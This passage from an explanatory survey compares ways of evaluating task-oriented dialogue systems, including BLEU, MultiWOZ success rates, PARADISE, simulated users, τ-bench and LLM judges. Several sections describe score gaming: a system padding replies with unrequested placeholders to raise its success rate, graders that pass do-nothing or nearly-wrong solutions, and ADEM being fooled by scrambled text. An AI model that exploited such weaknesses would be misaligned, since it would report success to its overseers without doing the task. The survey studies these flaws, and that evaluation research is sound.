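Even if all results were scored with the same program, sampling error would make small gaps doubtful. With 1,000 test conversations, a success rate of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of about 2.5 points either way. Because systems are tested on the same conversations, the difference between two of them is usually less uncertain than their separate intervals suggest, but a one-point lead is still weak evidence that one is better.

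### A system that beat the human assistants

Nekvinda and Dušek also scored the human assistants' replies, which had a success rate of 90.9. One system had a higher success rate, 93.5, but the lowest BLEU score of the 13 systems.

The system whose replies were furthest from the human ones by BLEU had the highest success rate, which counts against BLEU as a sign of task success. This is only one case among 13 systems, but it is the one that matters most to a developer who uses BLEU to pick the most successful system.

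This doesn't show that the system served users better than people did, because the scoring program counts placeholders, and a system can raise its success rate by offering details that nobody requested. Suppose a system ended every recommendation with "the phone number is [phone], the address is [address] and the postcode is [postcode]". Whenever it recommended a suitable restaurant, it would cover almost anything the user could ask for. Its BLEU score would be poor because human assistants rarely write like that, and here the poor score would reflect a real fault. BLEU and the success rate each miss something, and adding them together doesn't fix either measure.

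*Collaborative and Proactive Management of Task-Oriented Conversations* reports 100 for both inform and success, well above the human scores. These results are weak evidence of how the system would do with real users, and they leave no room for the benchmark to show that a later system is better.

### Differences in the BLEU calculation itself

BLEU scores for the same delexicalised text still depend on how each program splits it into words. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Matt Post (2018) showed that papers rarely mention such settings and found differences of up to 1.8 points between common configurations in machine translation. Most of the variation came from how researchers split and normalised the reference text.

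Placeholders make BLEU scores for dialogue especially sensitive to tokenization. Suppose the reference is "you can call them on [phone]" and the reply is "you can reach them on [phone]". If the scoring program treats [phone] as one token, no four-token sequence matches and the BLEU score is 0. If it splits off the brackets, [phone] becomes three tokens, two four-token sequences match, and the score is 0.59. The effect is much smaller over a whole test set, but it can still be as large as the gains papers report.

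Post's remedy was SacreBLEU, a program that splits the text itself, always in the same way, and prints a short line recording its settings for authors to copy into their papers. Few authors did so at first. Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, found no implementation details in 63.6% of the 2023 papers they examined that used BLEU.

SacreBLEU only partly solves the problem of comparing BLEU scores on MultiWOZ, because each team changes the references when it delexicalises them, before running any scoring program. In translation, everyone can score against the same unmodified reference. On MultiWOZ, the replies and the references both have to be in one agreed style, so a shared script for the whole benchmark matters more than a shared BLEU program.

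### Why corpus-based success is not task success

No user takes part in the test that produces the inform and success rates, although the names suggest that these rates measure whether users got what they wanted. The system writes each reply for a conversation that other people have already finished.

In the train example, the recorded user begins by asking for a train on Saturday. Suppose the system under test falsely replies that no trains run on Saturdays. A real traveller would pick another day or give up, but the recorded user goes on to say that they are travelling from Ely to Cambridge, because that is what the crowd worker wrote in answer to the human assistant. The recorded history also leaves out the false reply, so if the system later offers a suitable train and writes "your reference number is [reference]", the conversation counts as a success. Some systems keep their own earlier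 replies in the conversation history, but the recorded user still can't react to them.

The test also does not check whether a booking was made, so a system that writes [reference] without calling a booking service gets the same credit as one that has booked eight seats.

Recorded conversations can also make a good system look worse. Suppose a system asks one more question than the human assistant did before it gives the phone number. A live user would answer the question and get the number. But the recorded conversation may end before the system's next turn, and the program then counts a failure. Systems that pace the conversation as the crowd workers did have an advantage on all three scores.

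*ESAinsTOD* describes end-to-end testing as closer to reality, which is true compared with tests that give the system the user's correct requirements. But it changes little on the user's side. In DarwinTOD's main experiments, for example, a simulated user only criticises the replies, and the next user turn comes from the dataset. Zhang and colleagues also ran separate trials with simulated and real users, and only such trials can show how a system recovers from its own mistakes.

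### How often researchers rely on automatic scores alone

Nekvinda and Dušek re-scored systems from 13 papers. Seven of the papers reported only BLEU, inform and success. All three scores come from the same recorded conversations, so these seven papers gave no evidence from live users. Only two of the 13 had people hold full conversations with the system.

The largest review devoted to task-oriented systems can't show how typical this is. Braggaar and colleagues searched four databases in December 2021 and screened 3,458 papers to select their 122 studies. In the last stage of screening, they removed papers that evaluated a system only with BLEU or F-scores (a measure of accuracy in classification), because such papers contained little about evaluation. That was reasonable for a review of evaluation methods, but it makes the field look more careful than it was.

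Schmidtová and colleagues surveyed 110 papers on text generation in general from two 2023 conferences, 102 of which evaluated a generation system. Of the 110, 98 used automatic metrics and 59 used human evaluation. Both were used in 53, so 45 papers used automatic metrics with no human evaluation. BLEU was the most common metric. The papers gave no reason for choosing the metric in 486 of roughly 630 uses. They cited earlier work that had used it in 65 uses, and its correlation with human judgments in only five.

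Ehud Reiter recalls in *NLG Evaluation* (2026) that by 2010 translation papers were expected to use BLEU, and human evaluation had become unusual at the main computational linguistics conferences, though researchers who specialised in text generation still insisted on it. He argues that comparison with a human reference no longer works well for language models, because their text can be better than the reference.

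Human evaluation has recently become less common again. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 text generation papers published between 2020 and 2025. About 95% used automatic metrics. The share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%, while the share that used a language model as a judge rose from under 1% to 46%. People who checked a sample agreed with the extracted answer about human evaluation for 90% of its papers, so the eight-point fall is not much larger than the possible error.

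A second survey supports it, however. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, counted papers on longer generated texts, leaving out translation and code:

| Year | Papers on longer texts | With human evaluation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 731 | 446 | 61% |
| 2024 | 871 | 573 | 66% |
| 2025 | 2,018 | 872 | 43% |

The number of papers with human evaluation rose in 2025, but the number without it rose much faster. The two surveys are not independent, since both cover the same main conferences and used language models to classify papers. Mei and colleagues checked 50 papers that their models had marked as having no human evaluation and found that three did have it, so the true shares of papers with human evaluation are slightly higher.

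Yang and colleagues found that dialogue papers were 1.16 times as likely as other papers to include human evaluation, after adjusting for year and conference, while translation papers were about half as likely. BLEU was still the most common automatic metric for dialogue. Across all the tasks they recorded, BLEU appeared in 2,384 papers and perplexity in 745.

Authors rarely say what they expect BLEU or perplexity to show. Yang and colleagues read 50 papers closely and found that only 12% of the mentions of BLEU named the quality it was supposed to measure. The papers that did name a quality disagreed about what BLEU and perplexity each measure, as did the studies that Braggaar and colleagues reviewed.

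None of these surveys counts papers that relied on BLEU alone, and their dialogue category mixes chatbots with booking systems. They record whether people took part in an evaluation, but not what they did. A paper in which three crowd workers rated the fluency of single replies counts the same as one in which users tried to book a train.

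## Trials in which systems talk with simulated and real users

When users try to book a train by talking with a system, researchers can check afterwards whether it made the right booking. Such trials are older than BLEU. In the 1990s, developers of telephone systems that read out train times already wanted to compare systems that completed the same tasks but took different amounts of the caller's time.

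### PARADISE

Marilyn Walker and three colleagues at AT&T published a method for this in 1997 and called it PARADISE (Paradigm for Dialogue System Evaluation). People receive a scenario, such as finding an evening train between two cities, talk with the system, and then answer questions about how satisfied they were. Walker and colleagues assumed that satisfaction depends on whether the task succeeded and on what the conversation cost the user:

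Performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ)

Here κ (kappa) measures task success, and each cᵢ is a cost, such as the number of turns or the number of times the user had to repeat something. N subtracts a measure's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which puts seconds and turns on the same scale. The weights α and wᵢ come from a linear regression that predicts users' satisfaction scores from the success and cost measures.

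Kappa corrects for lucky guesses:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of slot values that agree with the scenario at the end of the conversation, and P(E) is the share that would agree by chance. A system that gets "morning or evening" right 75% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, has a κ of 0.5. A system that picks the right city 75% of the time from 100 equally likely ones has a κ of about 0.75.

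Suppose the regression gives task success a weight of 0.5 and the number of turns a weight of 0.3. A system whose success is one standard deviation above average, but whose conversations are two standard deviations longer than average, scores 0.5 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = −0.1, so users would like it slightly less than an average system.

Unlike the combined score on MultiWOZ, PARADISE takes its weights from users' satisfaction ratings. The weights still describe only the users and systems in the study, so a company whose callers change would need new ones. The ratings can also mislead, because a caller who gets the wrong train time and doesn't yet know it may report being satisfied. The regression would then give task success too little weight.

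### Sixteen systems and one simulated user

PARADISE was the first widely accepted scheme for evaluating task-oriented systems, according to *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?* (Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020). Because PARADISE needs people to test every system, and developers may want to test many, Takanobu and colleagues ran most of their trials with a simulated user, a program that plays the customer.

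Researchers assembled 16 systems from published components and tested each on the same 1,000 user goals, based on MultiWOZ. A goal lists what the user wants, such as a Japanese restaurant in the centre, and what the user must find out, such as its address and phone number. About two thirds of the goals involved more than one domain, for example a restaurant and a train.

The simulated user keeps the unfinished parts of its goal on a stack. At each turn, one component converts the system's reply into dialogue acts, hand-written rules update the stack and choose what to say next, and a third component finds a sentence that expresses it. If the system reports that no restaurant meets the simulated user's requirements, the user can change them. A conversation succeeds if, within 20 turns, the system offers something that meets every requirement and gives the user every detail it needs. Unlike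 the inform and success rates on recorded conversations, this test penalises a system whose false answer misdirects the conversation.

Two of the systems differed only in how they put dialogue acts into words. One used Wen and colleagues' 2015 generator, and the other picked a random corpus sentence with the right dialogue act.

| Sentence component | BLEU | Success with the simulated user | Average turns |
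|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues' generator | 51.6 | 43.0% | 13.4 |
| Sentences retrieved from the corpus | 33.1 | 80.9% | 6.8 |

The component with the much higher BLEU score gave about half the success rate. Takanobu and colleagues suggest that slot errors matter more than BLEU here. The generator's slot error rate was only 3.1%, but errors accumulate over a conversation. If errors were independent, a system that stated 20 slot values per conversation would make at least one error in about 47% of conversations.

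The simulated user may account for part of the gap. It interprets every reply with a component trained on the same corpus, so sentences retrieved from that corpus should be easy for it to interpret. People might have understood the generator's sentences better than it did. Takanobu and colleagues did not test this system with people, so their evidence for the reversal of BLEU and success comes only from a simulated user.

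A comparison of three models that decide what to say and how to say it in one step gave a similar result. All three used the same understanding component and the same rules for tracking the conversation's state.

| Model | BLEU | Success on recorded conversations | Success with the simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDSA | 23.6 | 68.9% | 34.3% |
| MDRG | 18.8 | 61.0% | 19.2% |
| LaRL | 12.8 | 79.2% | 47.7% |

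LaRL had the lowest BLEU score and the highest success rate. Its inform rate on recorded conversations was 82.8, against 82.9 for HDSA, but the usual MultiWOZ formula, which includes BLEU, gives LaRL a combined score of 93.8 and HDSA 99.5. Without BLEU, LaRL would have ranked first. The success rate on recorded conversations ranked the three models correctly but was far too high for all of them, partly because a system's earlier mistakes don't show up in recorded conversations.

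Scores for other components can also mislead. The state tracker COMER recorded all the user's requirements correctly at 48.8% of turns, compared with 46.7% for another tracker, SUMBT. In complete systems that were otherwise the same, the simulated user succeeded 17.3% of the time with COMER and 27.8% with SUMBT.

### The same systems with people

Takanobu and colleagues then had 100 crowd workers talk with each of five systems and judge whether the task had succeeded.

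| System | Success with the simulated user | Success with people | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate components, retrieved sentences | 80.9% | 62% | 0.57 |
| DAMD, a single end-to-end model | 48.5% | 23% | 0.55 |
| LaRL with separate understanding and tracking | 47.7% | 23% | 0.53 |
| LaRL with SUMBT | 40.4% | 14% | 0.46 |
| SUMBT, retrieved sentences | 27.8% | 27% | 0.72 |

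People succeeded less often than the simulated user with every system, though the difference for the last one was negligible. Takanobu and colleagues attribute the gap to the systems and the simulator having learned from the same limited set of conversations. Real users word things differently and ask unexpected questions. For example, one asked the best system to confirm that it had booked seven seats.

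The correlations of 0.46 to 0.72 compare simulated and human results separately for each system. On Reiter's scale, four are low and one is at the bottom of the medium band. Takanobu and colleagues call the agreement moderate and consider simulation a valid substitute for human trials early in development. They warn, however, that it greatly overestimates success.

The simulated user identified the best system, but the system it ranked last came second with people. Across the five systems, the correlation between success rates with simulated and real users is 0.84. Without the best system it is −0.30, so nearly all the agreement comes from one outlier, as in some of the translation studies. With 100 conversations per system, the differences between 27%, 23% and 23% could easily be chance. The trial therefore shows that the simulator can identify a system that is far ahead, but it is too small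 to show how well the simulator ranks systems that are close together.

The human trial also tests BLEU without relying on the simulator. The first and last systems in the table use the same sentence component, which has a BLEU score of 33.1, but people succeeded with one system 62% of the time and with the other 27%. The difference comes from how the systems understand the user and keep track of the request, which BLEU does not measure when it is computed on sentences written from correct dialogue acts.

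Workers also rated how appropriate the replies were, from 1 to 5. The two systems with the highest success rates also had the highest ratings. But LaRL with SUMBT had a lower success rate than the other LaRL system and a slightly higher rating (2.49 against 2.41). These workers had just tried to complete a task with the system, whereas the raters in the BLEU studies read single replies.

### τ-bench

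Rule-based simulated users need hand-written rules for every domain. Since 2024 most researchers have instead used a language model to play the user, giving it a description of the customer and the problem. The best-known test of this kind is τ-bench, released in June 2024 by Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline.

In one shop task, a simulated customer wants to return an air purifier. The customer receives instructions with a name, a postcode and a reason for the return, and reveals these in conversation. The system receives the shop's written policy and tools for searching and changing a database of customers and orders. It must identify the customer, find the order, check that the policy allows the return, and call the right tool with the right item and refund method.

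A program then decides whether the task succeeded. It compares the final state of the database with the state that the correct actions would have produced, and searches the system's replies for any facts the customer had to be told. Both checks must pass, so a system that claims to have arranged the return without calling the tool fails. Wording affects the result only for the required facts. The program searches for these as exact strings, so a reply that gives an amount in words could fail where the same amount in figures would pass.

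These trials come much closer to the question about the table for four than any score in the earlier sections, and they also show which steps in a conversation matter most. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared the actions of three language models with a correct solution for each task. It separated actions that change the database, such as cancelling a booking, from actions that only look something up. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra deviation from the correct number of database-changing actions cut the odds of success by 96%, compared with 19% for lookups. Actions that change the database made up only 14% to 18% of steps. Some of this difference follows from the definition of success, since the program inspects the database and ignores lookups. But a customer would judge in much the same way, because an unnecessary search takes a few seconds, while an unnecessary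 cancellation leaves them without a flight.

Sierra has extended the test twice, with τ²-bench in June 2025 and τ³-Bench in March 2026. τ²-bench added a telephone company, where the simulated customer can also act, for example by changing a setting on the phone. According to Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, the newest version adds a bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents. At its launch the best model, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of the banking tasks, and about 40% when it received exactly the documents it needed. So the model often failed to apply the rules even when it had them.

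τ³-Bench also includes spoken conversations with accents, background noise and interruptions. Language models that reason before answering completed about 85% of the customer-service tasks by text at launch, and models that answer directly about 54%. Voice systems completed 31% to 51% with clean audio and 26% to 38% in realistic conditions. Often the system misheard one letter of a name or an email address, could not verify the customer, and failed everything that depended on it. A single letter would hardly affect BLEU on a transcript of the call.

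In OpenRouter's runs of *τ²-Bench*, GPT-5.1 had the best score on the older airline tasks on 20 November 2026, at 80.0%. OpenRouter tests models through the companies that host them, and it uses the results to compare those companies rather than to find the most capable model. With only 50 tasks, a single run at 80% has a 95% confidence interval of about 11 points either way.

### Faulty tasks

Errors in the answer key may also make a high score impossible to improve. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on Princeton University's leaderboard for AI agents, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, such as incorrect answers, contradictory policies or ambiguous descriptions. The leaderboard now bases its main results on the remaining tasks, which are covered in *τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

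Cuadron and colleagues, who work at Amazon, give two examples of wrong answer keys. In a shop task, the key has the system exchange an item for an identical one, although the policy requires a different option. In an airline task, the key has the system send a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, and this customer has done neither. A system that follows the policy fails both tasks. The team corrected the shop and airline tasks and released them as τ-Bench Verified.

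Researchers can disagree about what counts as an error. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, calls the same compensation rule in τ²-bench ambiguous. The policy allows a certificate "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling", and Cao accepts a reading that doesn't require a change or cancellation. In one task that depends on this rule, three models made four attempts each, and all twelve failed because the models withheld the certificate.

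Cao found that seven of the 50 airline tasks depended on policies that a competent human agent could read in more than one way. Without those seven tasks, GPT-5's score rose from 60.0% to 64.5%, and its lead over the Chinese model Kimi-K2-Thinking grew from 12.5 to 16.2 points. The ambiguous tasks lowered the strongest model's score most, because it happened to resolve the ambiguities differently from the annotator.

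BLEU with one reference has a similar weakness, since it treats one acceptable answer as the only one. This assumption does much less harm in τ-bench, where a request to return an air purifier can have many good replies but usually only one correct result in the database. The assumption fails when the policy allows more than one result, and Cao's comparison of the two domains suggests when that happens. The shop's policy had two ambiguities, but neither affected any task, because the shop's tools reject any action that would depend on them. The airline's tools do not check whether a customer is eligible for compensation or cancellation, so the system has to interpret the rules itself.

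Sierra used several outside audits to correct the tasks in τ³-Bench. It changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven of Cao's. Cao objects that Sierra changed the customers' instructions and the expected actions but not the policies. Two of the revised tasks now conflict over the same rule. In one, the system should upgrade a basic economy ticket so that it can change the flight, and in the other it should refuse.

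Graders can also pass systems that should fail. *Veritas* (2026) checked the grading of 146 τ²-bench tasks by running deliberately wrong solutions. In 33 tasks, the grader rejected a system that did nothing but accepted one that was nearly right but still wrong. In another 24, a system that did nothing passed the database comparison because the correct outcome leaves the database unchanged, as it would when the system should refuse a request. τ²-bench also checks for expected actions in some tasks, so passing the database comparison doesn't always mean passing the task.

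Researchers can find and correct faults like these because each task has a definite result that people can argue about. They can't correct BLEU in the same way, because a low score for a good paraphrase doesn't come from a mistake in any particular reference.

### Does the choice of simulated customer matter?

In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer, so even with a perfect answer key, the benchmark would measure how well a system serves a language model. Two studies in 2026 replaced the simulated customer with people.

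Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, first changed only the language model that played the customer. The system under test was always GPT-4o, a 2024 model much weaker than current ones. On the 115 shop tasks, its success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Published papers often claim progress on differences smaller than these almost 9 points, so two teams that use different simulated customers can't compare their results directly. Sonnet 4.5 may be a better customer, or it may have seen the tasks during training.

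The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person received instructions for four tasks and chatted with GPT-4o to complete them. The full set of tasks was too large, so the researchers chose 18 of varied difficulty. To measure difficulty, they ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both system and customer, then picked three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five.

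The success rate with US participants was 45.2%, on average about 5 points below the rate with simulated customers on the same 18 tasks. The simulated rate is 50% because the tasks were chosen to have simulated success rates of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100%, which average 50%. The 67.8% that GPT-4o achieved with a simulated GPT-4o customer on all the shop tasks is not comparable, because the 18 tasks are harder on average.

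An average can look right because errors in opposite directions cancel. Seshadri and colleagues prevent this with a calibration error, adapted from a measure of how well a classifier's stated confidence matches its accuracy:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × | sᵢ(people) − sᵢ(simulated) |

Here sᵢ is the success rate on tasks of difficulty level i, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where the simulated customer never succeeded, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time. These gaps of 30.8 and 21.0 points average 25.9 points. Over all six levels, the calibration error was 15.1 points.

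Some of this error would appear even if the simulated customers behaved exactly like people, because five runs give only a rough estimate of a task's difficulty. A system with a true success rate of 15% on a task fails all five runs about 44% of the time. The researchers then class the task as a 0% task, and any new set of users will seem to do better on it. The same effect makes the easiest tasks look harder with new users. The calibration error therefore overstates how much simulated and real customers differ, though this effect is unlikely to account for all of the 21-point gap on tasks of medium difficulty.

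This problem does not affect comparisons between groups of people, because every group did tasks from the same set. Seshadri and colleagues compared white speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary.

| Age | Success, Standard American English | Success, African American Vernacular English |
|---|---|---|
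| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% |
| All | 50.6% | 39.4% |

The 11-point gap is statistically significant after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The oldest group of Black participants had only 22 people, so its figure is less certain. Among people aged 18 to 34, success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria were between 43.5% and 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not significant.

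A single simulated customer gives one success rate for everyone, so it can't reveal a gap in success between groups. The simulation's calibration error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A company that relied on it would get the least accurate estimates for the second group, which is also the group it serves worst.

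### How simulated customers behave

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study with a newer system, GPT-5.2, in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people in the United States play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks. Three separate groups each covered every task, which gave 495 conversations. The researchers then had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks.

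An index from 0 to 100, the average of six scores, measured how closely each model resembled people. Four scores concern the customers' messages and cover style, how much information customers give at once, how they handle uncertainty and questions, and how they react when something goes wrong. The fifth is based on calibration error, and the sixth compares the answers that models and people gave to a questionnaire after the conversation.

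To score the messages, Zhou and colleagues count features such as polite words and compare the model's rate M with the human rate H:

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages contained a polite expression such as "please" or "thanks", compared with 15.3% of people's. This gives a similarity of 100 × 30.6 / 64.3, or about 48. Messages of three words or fewer made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 29.0% of people's, which gives a similarity of about 7.

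The three groups of people scored 92.7 on the index when compared with each other, while the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. For example, the older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and GPT-5 scored 72.4. The index compares average rates over many conversations, so a model could score well even if none of its conversations resembled a real one.

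The air purifier task illustrates the difference between human and simulated customers. When the system asked for a name, a postcode and an order number, the human typed only a name and a postcode, then had trouble proving who they were, and later was not sure which order it was. That conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, gave the same details in full sentences, said that it did not remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

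The system also did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers than with real people. GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with these models. It completed fewer tasks with four models that other researchers had specially trained to imitate users than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the four models' poor instruction-following rather than realism, since they also scored low on the index.

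Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini a more realistic simulated customer by telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, its messages became less polite and it revealed less at the start, both of which brought it closer to human behavior. But it expressed too much uncertainty, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. This was one prompt for one model, so a better prompt may exist, but the result shows that making a simulated customer more human in one respect can make it less human in others.

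### Disagreement between the program and the customer

Zhou and colleagues also asked people after each conversation whether the system had completed their task. People reported success in 70.6% of the conversations that the database-comparison program marked as failures, and failure or only partial success in 33% of those it marked as successes. Reports of success were therefore about equally common in both groups. Ratings of efficiency, of how human the system seemed, and of its overall performance were also nearly the same for both groups.

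Zhou and colleagues conclude that the program's results are largely unrelated to quality as people perceive it. This is a serious finding for a benchmark that measures whether systems serve customers, but it does not show that the program is usually wrong, because its results and people's judgments can differ in several ways.

- The answer key may be faulty. Zhou and colleagues used the original tasks, before the corrections in τ³-Bench.
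- The program gives the same pass to a completed request and to a correct refusal. Of the conversations in which people said that a policy had prevented the request, 81% passed.
- The customer can't see the database. If the system refunds the wrong card and reports that the refund is on its way, a participant will probably report success.
- The participant may have departed from the instructions. Someone who was supposed to exchange a red suitcase but agreed to keep it leaves the database in the wrong state and may still be satisfied.

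Seshadri and colleagues found support for the last explanation when they read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with a simulated customer, and decided who was responsible for each failure. With people, the customer alone was responsible in 62.2% of cases and the system alone in 24.5%. With the simulated customer, it was the customer in 40.0% and the system in 48.9%. A real customer who changes their mind has not failed, because they have no instructions to depart from, but in a role-play the program counts this as the system's failure.

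Database checks and customers' reports therefore measure different things, so a developer needs both. For example, a database check can confirm that a refund went to the right card, but the developer needs the customer's report to learn that the customer had to explain which card to use eight times.

### Comparing systems with each other

Both 2026 studies used one system with many kinds of customer. They show that a simulated success rate can't be taken as the rate real customers would experience, but they don't show whether simulated results rank different systems in the wrong order. If polite, well-informed simulated customers raised every system's success rate by 10 points, a developer could still choose the best system from simulated results.

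Of the three trials, only Takanobu and colleagues' compared several systems with both simulated and real users, and its five systems are from 2020 or earlier. The same system ranked first with both kinds of user, but every other place changed. There is also reason to expect the order of current systems to change, because a simulated customer who states everything at the start greatly helps a system that handles only complete requests but does little for one that asks good questions when a customer is vague.

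Zhou and colleagues recommend that researchers first compare systems broadly with simulated customers, then have people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain, and report whether the ranking stays the same. This costs far less than having people complete every task, but the smaller human trial can confirm only large differences between systems.

### Customers with needs of their own

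All the participants in these trials were acting out scenarios. Someone who fails to return an imaginary air purifier loses nothing, so they have less reason than a real customer to persist, complain or check the result. Zhou and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study.

A company can avoid the problem with an A/B test, in which it assigns real customers at random to two versions of its system and compares the outcomes. Two common measures are the resolution rate, the share of conversations that end without a human agent taking over, and the repeat-contact rate, the share of customers who come back about the same issue within, say, a week. The resolution rate alone can mislead, because a customer who gives up and leaves counts as resolved. The repeat-contact rate will include that customer if they contact the company again in that time, but not if they go to a competitor instead.

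Such tests need many customers. If a new version raises the share of conversations that end well from 70% to 72%, a company needs about 8,000 conversations with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A busy call centre handles that many quickly, but a research team that pays participants can't afford them. Companies could also use these tests to measure how well perplexity or a simulated customer predicts real outcomes, as Reiter suggested for BLEU.

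## Studies that compare trained metrics and language-model judges with people

Most research teams cannot run an A/B test on thousands of customers, so they have looked for automatic scores that agree with human judgments better than BLEU does. Early ones came from neural networks trained on human ratings. Today most teams write a set of scoring rules, called a rubric, and prompt a general-purpose language model to apply it. Researchers have compared both methods with human judgments, though in several recent studies a single author of the paper supplied all of those judgments.

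### Metrics trained on human ratings

Ryan Lowe and colleagues built the first well-known trained metric for dialogue, ADEM, in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017). They collected ratings from 1 to 5 for about 4,100 replies to Twitter conversations and trained a network to predict them. The network converts the conversation, the recorded reply and the system's reply into vectors (lists of numbers) c, r and r̂, and computes

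score = (cᵀ M r̂ + rᵀ N r̂ − α) / β

Training sets the matrices M and N, and the constants α and β bring the result into the range of the ratings. The term with M is high when the reply suits the conversation, and the term with N is high when it resembles the recorded reply. A good reply can therefore score well even if it shares no words with the recorded one.

ADEM's correlation with human ratings of single replies was about 0.4, far above BLEU's on the same data. Its correlation with ratings of whole systems was about 0.95, but there were only four systems, counting a human writer as one.

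Two years later, in *Re-evaluating ADEM* (2019), Ananya Sai and colleagues tried to fool ADEM and found that simply reversing the order of a reply's words could make its scores misleading. The formula helps explain why. For a given conversation and recorded reply, only r̂ varies, so the score rises steadily as r̂ moves in one direction. Any text whose vector lies far enough in that direction gets a high score, even if no person could understand it. The training replies were written by people and ordinary systems, so their ratings probably did little to teach ADEM to penalise scrambled text.

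*USR* (2020), by Shikib Mehri and Maxine Eskenazi, scores a reply without comparing it to a recorded one. One part hides each word of the reply in turn and measures how well a language model predicts it, which is close to perplexity. Another part estimates how likely the reply is to be the real next turn instead of a random one. A regression combines the parts into one score. On two chat datasets, USR's correlation with human ratings was 0.42 and 0.48 for single replies, and 1.0 across the five or six systems in each dataset. Both parts could still give a high score to a wrong reply, such as "your table is booked for 9 pm" when the customer asked for 7, because it is a predictable sentence and a plausible next turn.

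### Comparing meanings instead of words

BERTScore, which Tianyi Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, keeps the reference but relaxes the matching. A language model represents each word, in its context, as a vector. For each word of the reply, BERTScore finds the most similar word in the reference:

precision = average, over the reply's words, of the highest similarity to any reference word

Recall does the same for the reference's words, and the final score is usually F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). "Seven" can now match "7", but "9" is also similar to "7" because both occur in the same kinds of sentence. Suppose the similarity of "9" and "7" were 0.8, and the other nine words of the earlier reply with the wrong time matched almost perfectly. The reply's precision would then be about 0.98, compared with its BLEU score of 0.71, so the newer metric would penalize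 the error that matters less than BLEU does.

COMET, published in 2020 by Ricardo Rei and colleagues at the translation company Unbabel, trains a network to predict human ratings from vectors for the source sentence, the translation and the reference. ADEM works in much the same way, but uses the conversation instead of the source sentence. COMET had much more data to train on, because the annual translation conference had been collecting ratings for years. But trained metrics of this kind did worse than simple character matching on single passages in the 2025 comparison described earlier.

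### Prompted judges

A language-model judge needs no training on ratings. The developer writes a prompt that contains the rubric, the text to be scored and often a reference, and asks for a number. *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (Mo, Quan and colleagues, 2026) used a rubric with six levels. A score of 1.0 means the text covers every action in the reference and adds no wrong ones, 0.6 means it covers some key actions but misses important parts, and 0 means it is unrelated.

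Language models can judge text in many ways. *G-Eval* (2023) averages the possible scores, weighting each by the probability that the judge gives it. If the judge gives 3 a probability of 0.2, 4 a probability of 0.5 and 5 a probability of 0.3, the result is 4.1. Other methods score separate criteria and add up the scores, or ask the judge which of two answers is better.

Mo and colleagues compared nine metrics, including GPT-4o-mini as a judge, with human scores on a task built from vehicle warranty claims. A model reads a customer's complaint and the technician's diagnosis, then writes the repair that should follow. People scored its output against the repair the technician had recorded, and GPT-4o-mini applied the same rubric.

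| Metric | How it compares the text with the reference | Spearman correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| BERT cosine similarity | One vector for each whole text | 0.733 |
| Language-model judge | Rubric | 0.724 |
| BLEURT | Network trained on altered sentences and human ratings | 0.703 |
| TF-IDF | Shared words, with rare words counting more | 0.683 |
| BERTScore | Most similar words | 0.676 |
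| Edit distance | Number of changes needed to turn one text into the other | 0.655 |
| Single-word precision | Shared words | 0.579 |
| BLEU | Shared word sequences | 0.579 |
| Word-pair precision | Shared word pairs | 0.530 |

BLEU is near the bottom of the table, though its correlation is much higher than in most of the dialogue studies, perhaps because mechanics describe repairs in short, repetitive phrases. The order at the top is less clear. If the correlations are based on the 200 cases of the main evaluation, the 95% confidence interval for the best metric runs from about 0.66 to 0.79, which includes the correlations of the next four metrics, among them TF-IDF, a decades-old way of counting shared words.

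The human ratings and the metrics also measured only whether the text matched the recorded repair, so a different but equally sound repair would score low on both.

### Known biases

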